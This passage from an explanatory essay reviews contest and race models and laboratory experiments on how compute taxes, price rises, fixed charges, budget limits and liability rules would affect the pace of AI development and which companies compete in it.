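| Unchanged | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 25 percent higher | 19.3 months | 18.0 months |
| 50 percent higher | 20.3 months | 18.0 months |
| Doubled | 22.1 months | 18.3 months |
| Ten times as high | 33.1 months | 28.5 months |

With fixed shares, a 50 percent tax that removes a third of the compute lengthens the race by 13 percent, or a little over two months. Even a tenfold increase in the price of compute doesn't double the length of the race.

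The last column follows from Gan's own assumptions. Arrival dates and danger depend on how much compute goes into research, and the companies' payoff does not depend on serving customers. When compute becomes 25 percent more expensive, each company raises its research share to 62.5 percent and does as much research as before. It can keep compensating this way until the price has risen by 90 percent, when research takes everything except the 5 percent for safety. Real companies could not go that far, because customers supply part of the money for the chips. But a company that believes, along with its investors, that it is 18 months from an enormous prize could choose to disappoint some of its customers. The delays in the middle column are better read as the most that a one-time price rise would achieve if spending held steady.

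### Why a one-time price rise delays so little

If a company's compute doubles every six months, that growth makes up for a doubling of the price of compute in six months. From then on, the company has the compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier, and its compute still doubles every six months. The finish comes less than six months later, because the research the company does with less compute still counts. The delay gets closer to six months in a longer race but never exceeds it. The corresponding limits are about two months for a 25 percent price rise and twenty months for a tenfold rise.

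If compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, an 18-month race would take 22.5 months, about as long as after a one-time doubling of the price. In a race that would otherwise take five years, doubling the price adds 5.8 months, but halving the growth rate adds 37 months, because the shortfall in compute widens every year.

A tax can change the slope only if it keeps rising. If spending stayed on its old path, the tax would have to double the price of compute every year to halve compute's growth, and by the end of the five-year race compute would cost about 270 times as much as without the tax. It is easier to imagine growth slowing because spending grows more slowly.

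Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that AI agents complete half of the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need compute. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, they conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

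They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them happens in the slower years. By contrast, a one-time doubling of the price of compute would delay every milestone by roughly seven months, about the time the time horizon takes to double, because OpenAI's compute had been growing about as fast as the horizon.

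The forecast depends on two assumptions, and errors in them would change the delay in opposite directions. The first is the link between compute and time horizon, which Whitfill and colleagues tested on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly in method. One straight line fitted both families well on a logarithmic scale, although the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, delays become much longer, and week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. The second assumption is that compute limits research and labour does not. Whitfill and colleagues note that this rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips. If one occurred, slower compute growth would cause a shorter delay, perhaps a much shorter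 one. Adding human researchers to the model matters much less. With OpenAI's staff growing as before, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### When a company leaves

In Gan's model, a race between two companies takes 27.7 months, almost ten months longer than a race between three. Doubling the price adds at most 4.1 months. A cost that drives out one of three companies could therefore delay the finish more by removing a competitor than by reducing the compute each company buys.

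When one of the three companies leaves the race, the remaining two cut their research share from 50 to 11 percent. Survivors in a Tullock contest raise their spending instead, because that model leaves out the danger that research creates. A month's lead is worth almost as much to each company after the rival leaves, falling from 2.75 to 2.5 percent of its stake. But each company now counts half of the danger its research creates instead of a third, so it has more reason to be careful. Companies that ignored the danger would put every spare chip into research whether they had one rival or three.

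The ten-month delay also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of the whole industry stays constant at any given research share. When one of three companies leaves, each survivor's research therefore becomes 50 percent more dangerous. This isolates how the number of companies affects their incentives, which is Gan's purpose, but it isn't what one would expect from an actual departure. Gan also considers the case where each company's research stays as dangerous as before. A survivor then demands a 7.5 percent reduction in danger for each month of delay, barely less than the 8.3 percent it demanded with two rivals. Gan's example of one company that practically stops its research, while the others respond as they like, suggests how much later the finish would come. The two rivals reduce their research share only to 35 percent, which by the arrival formula means a finish after about 20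 months. One company's departure might therefore delay the finish by two months or by ten, and most of the difference comes from how dangerous each company thinks its own work is.

Even the two-month delay depends on the departing company's chips going out of use. Each company in the model has its own stock of compute, which doesn't change when a rival leaves. If the survivors bought the chips, they would have 50% more compute, and the finish could come sooner than if the rival had stayed.

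### Whether slower companies are safer

Most people who want to slow the race want to make it safer, and in Gan's model higher compute prices would do that. If the price of compute doubled and companies kept devoting the same share of it to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent. Safety knowledge in the model grows with time and with the share of compute a company devotes to safety, but not with the total amount of compute, so expensive chips slow capabilities research but not safety research.

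Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make safety depend on compute as well. Each company buys compute at a common price and divides it between performance and safety. A company's performance is proportional to its performance compute raised to the power β, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to its safety compute raised to the power α, divided by its performance raised to the power θ. The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

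They find that when companies are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a higher price makes every company halve both its safety compute and its performance compute. The cut in safety compute makes a disaster more likely, but the cut in performance compute makes it less likely because the systems are weaker. If a company's odds of avoiding disaster were 4 to 1, they rise to 4.8 to 1 when θ is 1.5 and fall to 3.4 to 1 when θ is 0.5.

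Nobody has measured θ for the systems that these companies hope to build. It is probably high if a more capable system is better at hiding its faults, and low if customers refuse to buy unsafe systems, as Jensen and colleagues suggest they would with self-driving cars. The companies in their model also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model omits any effect that a price has on safety by reducing the number of competitors. A related result suggests that this effect could be large. Giving one company a small discount on compute that its rival doesn't get can make disaster more likely, but a large enough discount makes it very unlikely, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured company has plenty of compute left for safety.

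### Races that stop for other reasons

Companies can also stop racing because of danger, even if costs don't rise. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks by two heads of AI companies that they would slow down if their rivals did. In its model, two companies develop a technology, and each chooses when to stop for good. A company's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. Each advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever, and this risk does not decline as the technology advances.

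A company that assumes its rival is standing still will continue as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. If another month would increase all later profits by 2 percent, the company continues if that month adds a 1 percent risk and stops if it adds 3 percent. When each company can immediately see whether the other has stopped, neither continues past the point where the two percentages are equal. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race, will stop too.

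The result depends on how quickly companies notice that a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes, even though both would prefer to stop together. Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may either stop at once or race to the end. With a lot of trust, two rational companies almost certainly stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is intermediate, because it tempts each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

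Fudenberg and Koh leave out development costs. A tax that takes the same percentage of profits at every stage does not change when companies stop, because the percentage gain from the next step stays the same. A cost of continuing does matter, but how much depends on its size relative to what the company stands to lose. If a company's future profits are worth $1,000 billion, a month with a 1 percent risk of disaster costs it $10 billion on average. A tax that added $1 billion to that month's bill would deter the company as much as another 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the profits were worth $10,000 billion, the same tax would deter it only as much as another 0.01 percentage points.

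## Models with limited money and unequal competitors

In the models so far, every company could raise as much money as it wanted to spend. Suppose instead that four companies are competing for $1,000 billion, and each would like to spend $187.5 billion but can raise only $100 billion. Economists call such a limit a *budget constraint*, and say it *binds* when the company would spend more without it. Each company spends its $100 billion on 2.5 million chips at $40,000 each. Another dollar's worth of chips would add $1.88 to its expected winnings, but it can't raise another dollar.

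With a 50 percent tax on chips, each company still spends $100 billion but gets 1.67 million chips, a third fewer, which is the same reduction as with unlimited money. A company that faced the tax alone would also still spend $100 billion, whereas with unlimited money it would have cut its purchases by three quarters. So when companies are at their spending limit, one company's response to a price rise is a good guide to how all of them would respond.

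Fixed charges matter much more when companies have reached their spending limits. A $10 billion licence fee wouldn't change how many chips companies buy if they could borrow freely, but it makes each company at its limit buy 10 percent fewer.

### Which contests draw the most money

Limited money also changes which kind of contest draws the most spending. *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) studies contests in which a bidder's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to a power R. The higher R is, the more reliably the biggest spender wins. An R of one gives the Tullock contest, and as R grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction. A higher R draws more spending when budgets are unlimited, but the paper shows that a lower R can draw more when budgets bind.

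For example, two companies compete for $1,000 billion, and one of them can raise only $100 billion.

| Total spending by both companies | Nobody short of money | One company limited to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | $500 billion | $316 billion |
| All-pay auction | $1,000 billion | $100 billion |

In the Tullock contest, the poorer company spends its whole $100 billion. The best reply to a rival that spends Y is to spend √(VY) − Y, so the richer company spends $216 billion and wins 68 percent of the time. In the all-pay auction, the richer company can win for certain by spending slightly more than $100 billion, so the poorer company has almost no reason to try. The poorer company spends nothing 90 percent of the time and averages $5 billion, while the richer company averages $95 billion. If one AI company has far more money than its rivals, a race that the best model wins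 outright may therefore draw less spending than a race in which luck matters more.

The all-pay figures assume that the richer company wins ties. If a coin toss decided ties, that company would want to spend just over $100 billion, but there is no smallest amount above $100 billion. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) points out that this kind of difficulty is why an equilibrium may not exist when budgets limit spending.

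Limits on money can also bring more companies into an all-pay auction. Che and Gale's 1998 article on lobbying caps covers limited funds as well as legal caps, and contests with more than two bidders. If three companies value the prize at $1,000 billion, $500 billion and $480 billion and all have unlimited money, only the first two compete, and together they spend $375 billion on average. If none can raise more than $150 billion, all three spend the full amount, for a total of $450 billion, because a one-in-three chance of winning is worth at least $160 billion to each of them. This result depends on the highest bidder always winning. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that a cap does not raise total spending in a Tullock contest.

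A company can have limited money without spending up to its limit. Che and Gale (1996), in *Expected Revenue of All-Pay Auctions...*, find that budgets limit bids less often when losers also pay than in an ordinary auction where only the winner does, because a bidder that may pay for nothing bids less to begin with. A company that borrows also pays more than its spending on chips shows. If it pays $15 billion in fees and interest to buy $100 billion of chips, the race has cost it $115 billion. Che and Gale (1997) therefore warn that total spending can understate what a contest wastes.

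### Who stays in when costs differ

Companies also face different costs, as when one designs its own chips and another rents them at a markup. Stein's (2002) *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* solves the Tullock contest for any number of competitors with unequal costs and shows which of them drop out.

Let company i pay c_i per unit of input and buy x_i units, and let X be the total that all companies buy. The condition for the best amount, with X − x_i for the rivals' inputs, is

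V · (X − x_i)/X² = c_i, which gives x_i/X = 1 − c_i · X/V

The left side of the second equation is the company's chance of winning. The chances of the k companies that buy anything add up to one. Adding the k equations therefore gives 1 = k − (X/V) · C, where C is the sum of the active companies' costs, and so

X = (k−1)V/C

chance of winning: 1 − (k−1) · c_i/C

Company i's chance of winning is positive only if c_i is less than C/(k−1). A company with higher costs buys nothing, because its first chip would raise its chance of winning from zero to about 1/X. That increase is worth V/X, which is less than the chip costs.

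Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009), in *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games*, state the rule in this form and note that at least two competitors always stay in. In their examples, four competitors with costs of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 all compete, but the fourth drops out if its cost is 4.5.

The cutoff equals the active companies' average cost multiplied by k/(k−1). With two companies in the race, a newcomer can enter if its costs are less than twice their average. With ten, its costs must be less than about 11 percent above the average. A crowded race is therefore much harder for inefficient companies to enter, even if their rivals are no more efficient than before. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, calculate how many efficient competitors it takes to shut out everyone else. Eleven are enough if the others' costs are 10 percent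 higher.

### How three kinds of tax change who competes

Two leaders each pay $40,000 per chip, and a newcomer pays $88,000, or 2.2 times as much. The prize is $1,000 billion, and no competitor is short of money. The table compares a 100 percent tax with a flat tax of $40,000 per chip, both of which double the leaders' price.

| | Leaders' price | Newcomer's price | Value of newcomer's first chip if it stays out | Newcomer's chance of winning | Total chips |
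|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $40,000 | $88,000 | $80,000 | 0 | 12.5 million |
| Tax of 100 percent | $80,000 | $176,000 | $160,000 | 0 | 6.25 million |
| Tax of $40,000 per chip | $80,000 | $128,000 | $160,000 | 11% | 6.9 million |

Without a tax, the newcomer stays out because its first chip would cost $8,000 more than it would be worth. The percentage tax doubles both the price of that chip and its value, so the newcomer still stays out. A percentage tax at any rate can't change who competes in this model, because it multiplies price and value by the same number. The flat tax raises the leaders' price by 100 percent but the newcomer's by only 45 percent, so the newcomer enters. Any flat tax above $8,000 would bring it in.

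So a tax can increase the number of competitors. In this example, it also raises total spending from $500 billion to $593 billion, although the companies together buy 44 percent fewer chips. Each leader's expected gain falls from $250 billion to $198 billion. The newcomer expects to gain only $12 billion, so also charging every company a $15 billion licence fee would keep it out again, while the leaders would pay the fee and keep competing.

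The flat tax helps the newcomer in the table only because its disadvantage is a higher price for the same chips. If it instead paid $40,000 per chip but needed 2.2 chips to do the work that a leader does with one, it would pay the flat tax 2.2 times and stay out, as it does under the percentage tax. A company that relies on cheap old chips would fare worse. If an old chip costs $10,000 and does a fifth of the work of a new one, the company pays $50,000 for the work of one new chip and can compete with the leaders. The flat tax, paid on all five old chips, raises that figure to $250,000 and drives the company out.

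The clean cutoff also depends on the first chip having a limited value. If each company's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of its chips, the first few chips are worth so much that every company buys some, however high the price. Cornes and Hartley show that no competitor's share falls to zero in such contests. With costs in the ratio 1 to 1 to 2.2, the newcomer would have a 22 percent chance of winning. A percentage tax wouldn't change that chance, and only a fixed charge could drive the newcomer out.

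### When the weaker company also has less money

A newcomer usually has a smaller budget as well as higher costs. Suppose that four large companies have $100 billion each and pay $40,000 for a chip, while a small company has $5 billion and pays $50,000 because it orders few. All five spend everything they have. The next table compares a 25 percent tax on chips, a flat tax of $10,000 per chip (the same increase for the large companies), and a fixed charge of $1 billion on each company.

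| | Chips bought by each large company | Chips bought by the small company | Small company's chance of winning | Its chance times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new cost | 2,500,000 | 100,000 | 0.99% | $9.9 billion |
| Tax of 25 percent | 2,000,000 | 80,000 | 0.99% | $9.9 billion |
| Tax of $10,000 per chip | 2,000,000 | 83,000 | 1.03% | $10.3 billion |
| Fixed charge of $1 billion | 2,475,000 | 80,000 | 0.80% | $8.0 billion |

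The fixed charge takes 20 percent of the small company's budget and 1 percent of a large one's. The small company also pays $1 billion under the percentage tax and ends up with the same number of chips. But under that tax each large company pays $20 billion and also loses a fifth of its chips, so the small company's chance of winning doesn't change. Under the fixed charge, the small company loses a fifth of its chips while each large company loses about 1 percent, so the small company's chance of winning falls. Total chip purchases fall by only about 1 percent.

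### Whose estimate of the prize counts

In a contest with unequal costs, a company's cost matters only relative to how much it values the prize. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) states the condition for staying in using c_i/v_i, the cost per unit divided by the competitor's own valuation of the prize. The newcomer facing a price of $88,000 per chip stayed out because it valued the prize at $1,000 billion, as the leaders did. It would have entered if it had valued the prize at more than $1,100 billion.

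This may be why people expect founders who believe in an enormous prize to shrug off any tax. But few founders have billions of dollars of their own. Where outsiders pay, the company competes only if the outsiders expect to get their money back with a sufficient return. If they put in I for T years and require a return of r a year, they need

p · V ≥ I · (1 + r)^T

where p is the chance of winning and V the prize, both as the investors estimate them. If the investors in the small company require 20 percent a year for three years, their $5 billion has to turn into $8.64 billion on average. A 0.99 percent chance at $1,000 billion is worth $9.9 billion, so they invest. After the fixed charge, their chance is worth only $8.0 billion, and they don't. The charge that ends the company's funding is a thousandth of the prize.

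The founder may believe that the chance of winning is 10 percent. By that estimate the company is worth $100 billion, and the founder would want to go ahead even if it cost ten times as much. But the founder still has to persuade the investors or find others who already agree. A founder who controls a very profitable company can instead pay for the race out of its earnings, and outside shareholders who disagree can do little except sell their shares.

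A change in any term of the condition can end the funding. If the small company's investors estimated the prize at $800 billion, their chance would be worth $7.9 billion and they would refuse even without a new cost. They would also refuse if they required a return of 26 percent a year instead of 20, or if founders and staff kept 15 percent of the shares. The percentage tax did no harm to the small company in the table, but if investors thought that success required 100,000 chips however many the rivals had, a price rise of 15 percent would end its funding. In a large company, by contrast, the investors' chance is worth $248 billion and they need it to be worth $173 billion, so the outlay could grow by 43 percent before they stopped.

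In this example, a losing company is worth nothing. If the small company could sell its chips, staff and customers for $2 billion after losing, its investors' expected return would rise by almost that much, and they would pay the fixed charge and stay. A fixed charge is therefore less likely to deter companies when losers are still worth a lot, although companies also have less reason to race in that case.

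Competition between entrants also reduces investors' margin. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows that if entry is cheap, competitors keep entering until their total spending, including entry fees, nearly equals the prize. For example, when a $10 billion fee lets ten identical companies into the Tullock contest for $1,000 billion, their chips and fees together cost as much as the prize. Even in a race for an enormous prize, the last company to enter may have a very thin margin.

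### Costs that come after failure

Investors have to pay for chips, taxes and licence fees whether or not the company wins. But they may not bear the full damages from an accident, because the law limits their losses to what they put in. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when someone who causes harm can't pay for all of it. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than the $100 million.

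If a company's AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected damage is $1 billion, the same as the fixed charge. But a company with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $50 million, or even less if it has already spent most of its money on chips that are losing value. A company with $100 billion in assets expects to pay the full $1 billion. Both expect to lose 1 percent of their assets, so a liability this large affects them roughly as a 1 percent tax would, and it does far less than the fixed charge to drive out the small company. If either company wins the race before the disaster happens, it can afford the damages, but an expected $1 billion is too little to make a $1,000 billion prize unattractive.

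Companies with few assets also take too little care. Suppose that $40 million of safety work would halve the chance of the disaster, to 0.5 percent, saving society $500 million on average. Under *strict liability*, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the small company doesn't do the work because it would save only half of its $50 million expected loss. The large company would save $500 million, so it does the work. Shavell finds that a *negligence rule*, under which a company pays only if it was careless, works better on companies with few assets. The small company then does the safety work because this frees it from liability, saving it the whole $50 million. This requires a court to determine what sufficient care would have been, which is difficult for a technology with so little history.

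Insurance alone doesn't solve the problem, because a company that can't pay damages has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70 percent of the premium on covering damages that someone else would otherwise bear. For the small AI company, the share would be 95 percent. Shavell concludes that such companies would buy no insurance if they didn't mind risk.

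The government could make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about whether to take on a dangerous activity and how carefully to do it, but that they may also shut out companies with few assets that should be allowed to take part. In the AI example, fairly priced insurance against a 1 percent chance of $100 billion in damages costs $1 billion. If the small company had to pay that premium in advance, it would lose a fifth of its budget, and its investors would refuse to fund it, as they did after the fixed charge. It could stay in the race if the insurer could observe its safety work and lower the premium accordingly. The $40 million of work would halve the premium to $500 million, and the company's chance of winning would then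 be worth about $8.9 billion to its investors, slightly more than the $8.64 billion they require. If the insurer couldn't observe the work, the premium would be the same with or without it, and the company would have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

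## Laboratory experiments with contests and races

Outsiders cannot observe how large a prize an AI company expects or how it rates its chances, so it is hard to check contest models against companies directly. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize, the price and the odds. Typically, a few dozen students each receive some money, the *endowment*, which they can spend on lottery tickets, competing with one or more of the others for a prize. A computer draws one ticket, its holder wins the prize, and everyone keeps the money they didn't spend. Each student's chance of winning is their share of the tickets, so this is a Tullock contest with students in place of companies.

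### Spending above the equilibrium

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such experiments. In the oldest, from 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. Each would spend $2 in equilibrium, but on average they spent significantly more. People also spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount in 28 of the 30 experiments. The median excess was 72 percent, and in several experiments the average participant lost money. The excess grows with the number of competitors. In one set of contests it was 30 percent with two people, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Nine people would together spend 89 percent of the prize's value in equilibrium, but these nine spent almost three times its value.

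Some of the excess probably comes from mistakes. In an experiment by Sheremeta, groups of four competed for 120 points, and the equilibrium was for each person to spend 22.5. People given 60 points spent 29.3 on average, and people given 40 spent 21.0, although both groups had enough to spend 22.5. Choosing an amount at random would lead to average spending of 30 out of 60 points and 20 out of 40, so many participants may have been close to guessing. Mistakes also reduce expected earnings only slightly. A person who spends 45 points while the other three spend 22.5 each expects to gain 3 points instead of 7.5, and a few lottery draws hardly reveal the difference.

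People may also enjoy winning. When Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero, more than 40 percent spent something, and those who spent more had also tended to spend more when the prize was 120 points. Others seem to care about finishing ahead of their rivals. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment that borrows Sheremeta's title, reanalysed the same 30 experiments. They found that people overspent more when they played only once. Overspending also rose with the endowment until the endowment reached about 1.4 times the prize, then fell, perhaps because people who feel rich care less about winning. They could not weight the experiments by size, as a proper meta-analysis would.

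Spending can stay the same when costs rise, as predicted, even if people overspend. If each of n players values winning at w points on top of the prize V, each spends (n−1)(V + w)/n² in equilibrium, which doesn't depend on the price of a ticket. People who choose at random how much money to spend would also spend as much on average at a high price as at a low one. The prediction would fail if people chose a number of tickets without regard to the price, because their spending would then rise with it.

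### When tickets cost more

Hörtnagl-Pozzo, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity in rent-seeking contests with multiple stages*, tested this with students at the University of Innsbruck. Four people competed in two pairs, and the winners met in a final for 240 points, worth €1.20. A ticket cost 1 point for one group of 100 students and 2.5 points for another 100. Everyone played 30 rounds, with changing opponents and a new endowment of 240 points each round.

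| All four contestants | Ticket costs 1 point | Ticket costs 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted total spending | 180 | 180 |
| Actual total spending | 305 | 287 |
| Predicted tickets | 180 | 72 |
| Actual tickets | 305 | 115 |

Both groups spent far more than the model predicts, and more than the prize was worth. The higher price hardly changed spending, and the difference was not statistically significant in either stage. The number of tickets bought fell by 62 percent, very close to the predicted 60.

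With only five sessions at each price, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on spending. The variation between sessions is compatible with anything from a 22 percent fall in spending to a 10 percent rise, which correspond to falls in tickets of 69 and 56 percent. Each student also saw only one price. Someone used to cheap tickets might react differently to a price increase, which is what a tax on an existing race would impose.

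The model was less accurate when contestants faced different prices. It predicts that someone who pays 2.5 points per ticket will spend less against a rival who pays 1, because the odds of winning are poor. In finals between the two types, students with cheap tickets did spend less than they spent against equals, but students with expensive tickets did not. In one version, the students with expensive tickets spent 86 points on average, compared with 76 in finals where both paid the high price. Hörtnagl-Pozzo and colleagues suggest that beating someone with an advantage may be especially satisfying. If companies behave the same way, those with higher costs will stay in a race longer than the models predict.

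### Entry fees and outside options

In *Contests with entry fees*, Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022) studied fixed charges with 120 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. Students competed in groups of two or three in six contests, each with a prize of 100 points ($10) and a different entry fee, from 0 to 110 points. They decided whether to enter and how much to bid without knowing how many others had entered. The table covers the groups of three, for whom the model predicts that everyone enters if the fee is no more than a ninth of the prize.

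| Entry fee | Predicted entry | Actual entry | Predicted bid | Actual bid | Actual bids per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82% | 22 | 42 | 102 |
| 11 | 100% | 81% | 22 | 44 | 107 |
| 25 | 70% | 71% | 21 | 42 | 90 |
| 40 | 50% | 69% | 18 | 39 | 81 |
| 70 | 22% | 44% | 10 | 36 | 48 |
| 110 | 0% | 18% | 0 | 43 | 23 |

A fee of 11 points changed almost nothing, as the model predicts. Higher fees kept students out, but fewer than predicted. At a fee of 40, the average group paid 165 points in fees and bids for a prize of 100. At a fee of 110, even a student who won without bidding would have lost 10 points, but 18 percent still entered. Duffy and colleagues point out that the only possible mistake at that fee is to enter. Those who entered bid nearly as much as before, so the fees reduced total bids mainly by reducing the number of bidders. Students who described themselves as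 willing to take risks entered more often and bid more, which suggests that a high fee leaves the competitors most willing to take risks in the race.

Duffy and colleagues added the fee to each student's endowment, so paying it never left anyone with less money to bid. The experiment therefore does not capture the effect of a licence fee on a company at its spending limit, which would have to cut its purchases to pay it.

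Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions*, also found that an entry fee reduced both the number of contestants and their spending. But participation was much lower than predicted, whereas Duffy and colleagues found it higher than predicted in most of their contests. The difference may come partly from how much people gave up by entering. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, paid people who stayed out. Fewer people entered when this payment was high than when it was low. Compared with the equilibrium, however, too many entered when it was high and too few when it was low.

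Boosey and colleagues also varied whether entrants learned how many rivals they had. This made no difference to total spending when the payment for staying out was low. When the payment was high and few people entered, total spending was much higher among those who knew the number of rivals, even though anyone who learned they were alone could win without spending anything. Boosey and colleagues attribute this to the pleasure of winning and to regret at giving up a sure payment and then losing. AI companies mostly know who their rivals are, so a charge that drives some of them out may reduce total spending by less than the models predict, because the few that remain compete harder.

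Chance may also attract entrants. In *Strategic and Natural Risk in Entrepreneurship*, Morgan, Orzen and colleagues had participants choose between an outside option and entering a market where they competed by investing. According to Boosey and colleagues, when luck as well as rivals' decisions affected the result, too many people entered and they invested too much.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

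None of these experiments lets people gain speed by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added that option in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where people were paired online as companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point per round if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6.

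From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had moved further then received 100 points, worth £2, or each received half if they tied. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. Each pair knew its maximum from the start. These rules give the following expected earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

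| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, a player who expects the rival to be safe earns more by being safe too. But a player who expects the rival to be unsafe earns more by being unsafe, even at 90 percent, because the loser gets almost nothing.

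From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the data did not support it. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played either.

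The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results surprised them. Its members chose unsafe development significantly more often than the others in direct comparisons, but the difference was not significant in regressions that cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. About 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

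The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the level of risk did. In one regression, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two people who both like to race will appear to copy each other. The analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for such differences. In that analysis, the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable regression and falls just short of statistical significance.

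Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that people take more risks when they fall behind. The evidence for this is weaker and comes from an exploratory analysis they did after their predictions had failed. In their fullest regression, if both players had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but this result is barely significant. The estimates also show that players who had just chosen unsafe development were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

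The experiment varied the risk of loss, not a price, so it provides little evidence about how many chips a company would buy after a tax. The risk is more like a tax on the winner's prize, at a rate that rises with how recklessly the winner raced. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut the expected earnings of two players who always raced from 27 points to 7, but did not measurably change how often people chose to race. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

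### From a £2 prize to a trillion dollars

Spending in these contests is a poor guide to what companies would spend, because contestants may spend a smaller share of a large prize than of a small one, as Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris found in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (2022). Boosey and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment with a similar pattern. A larger prize drew more entrants and more investment, but both were higher than predicted when the prize was low and lower than predicted when it was high.

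The response to a price may carry over better. Dickson and colleagues consider a contest in which n people share a prize Z in proportion to their effort. If v′ is the value of another dollar to someone who already has an equal share, and each unit of effort costs the same, each person spends

(n−1)/n² · Z · v′

The price of effort does not appear in this formula. The size of the prize affects how much people spend, but raising the price of effort leaves their spending the same and reduces how much effort they buy.

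Companies may also respond to costs differently than students do. A company can hire analysts to calculate its odds, so mistakes probably explain less of its spending, but a founder may enjoy winning even more than a student does. In the Innsbruck experiment, students who lost everything in one round received another 240 points in the next, whereas a company that keeps overspending eventually runs out of money. Sheremeta reports that people bid less when they have earned their endowment than when the experimenter gives it to them. Founders who spend investors' money may behave more like people who were given their endowment, although investors can stop funding them.

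Players in the laboratory can improve their chances only by buying tickets, and the experimenter sells them as many as they can afford at a fixed price. Companies can spend money on engineers instead of taxed chips, and chips may be in short supply, so we cannot use the 62 percent fall in ticket purchases to estimate how much a similar price rise would reduce chip purchases.

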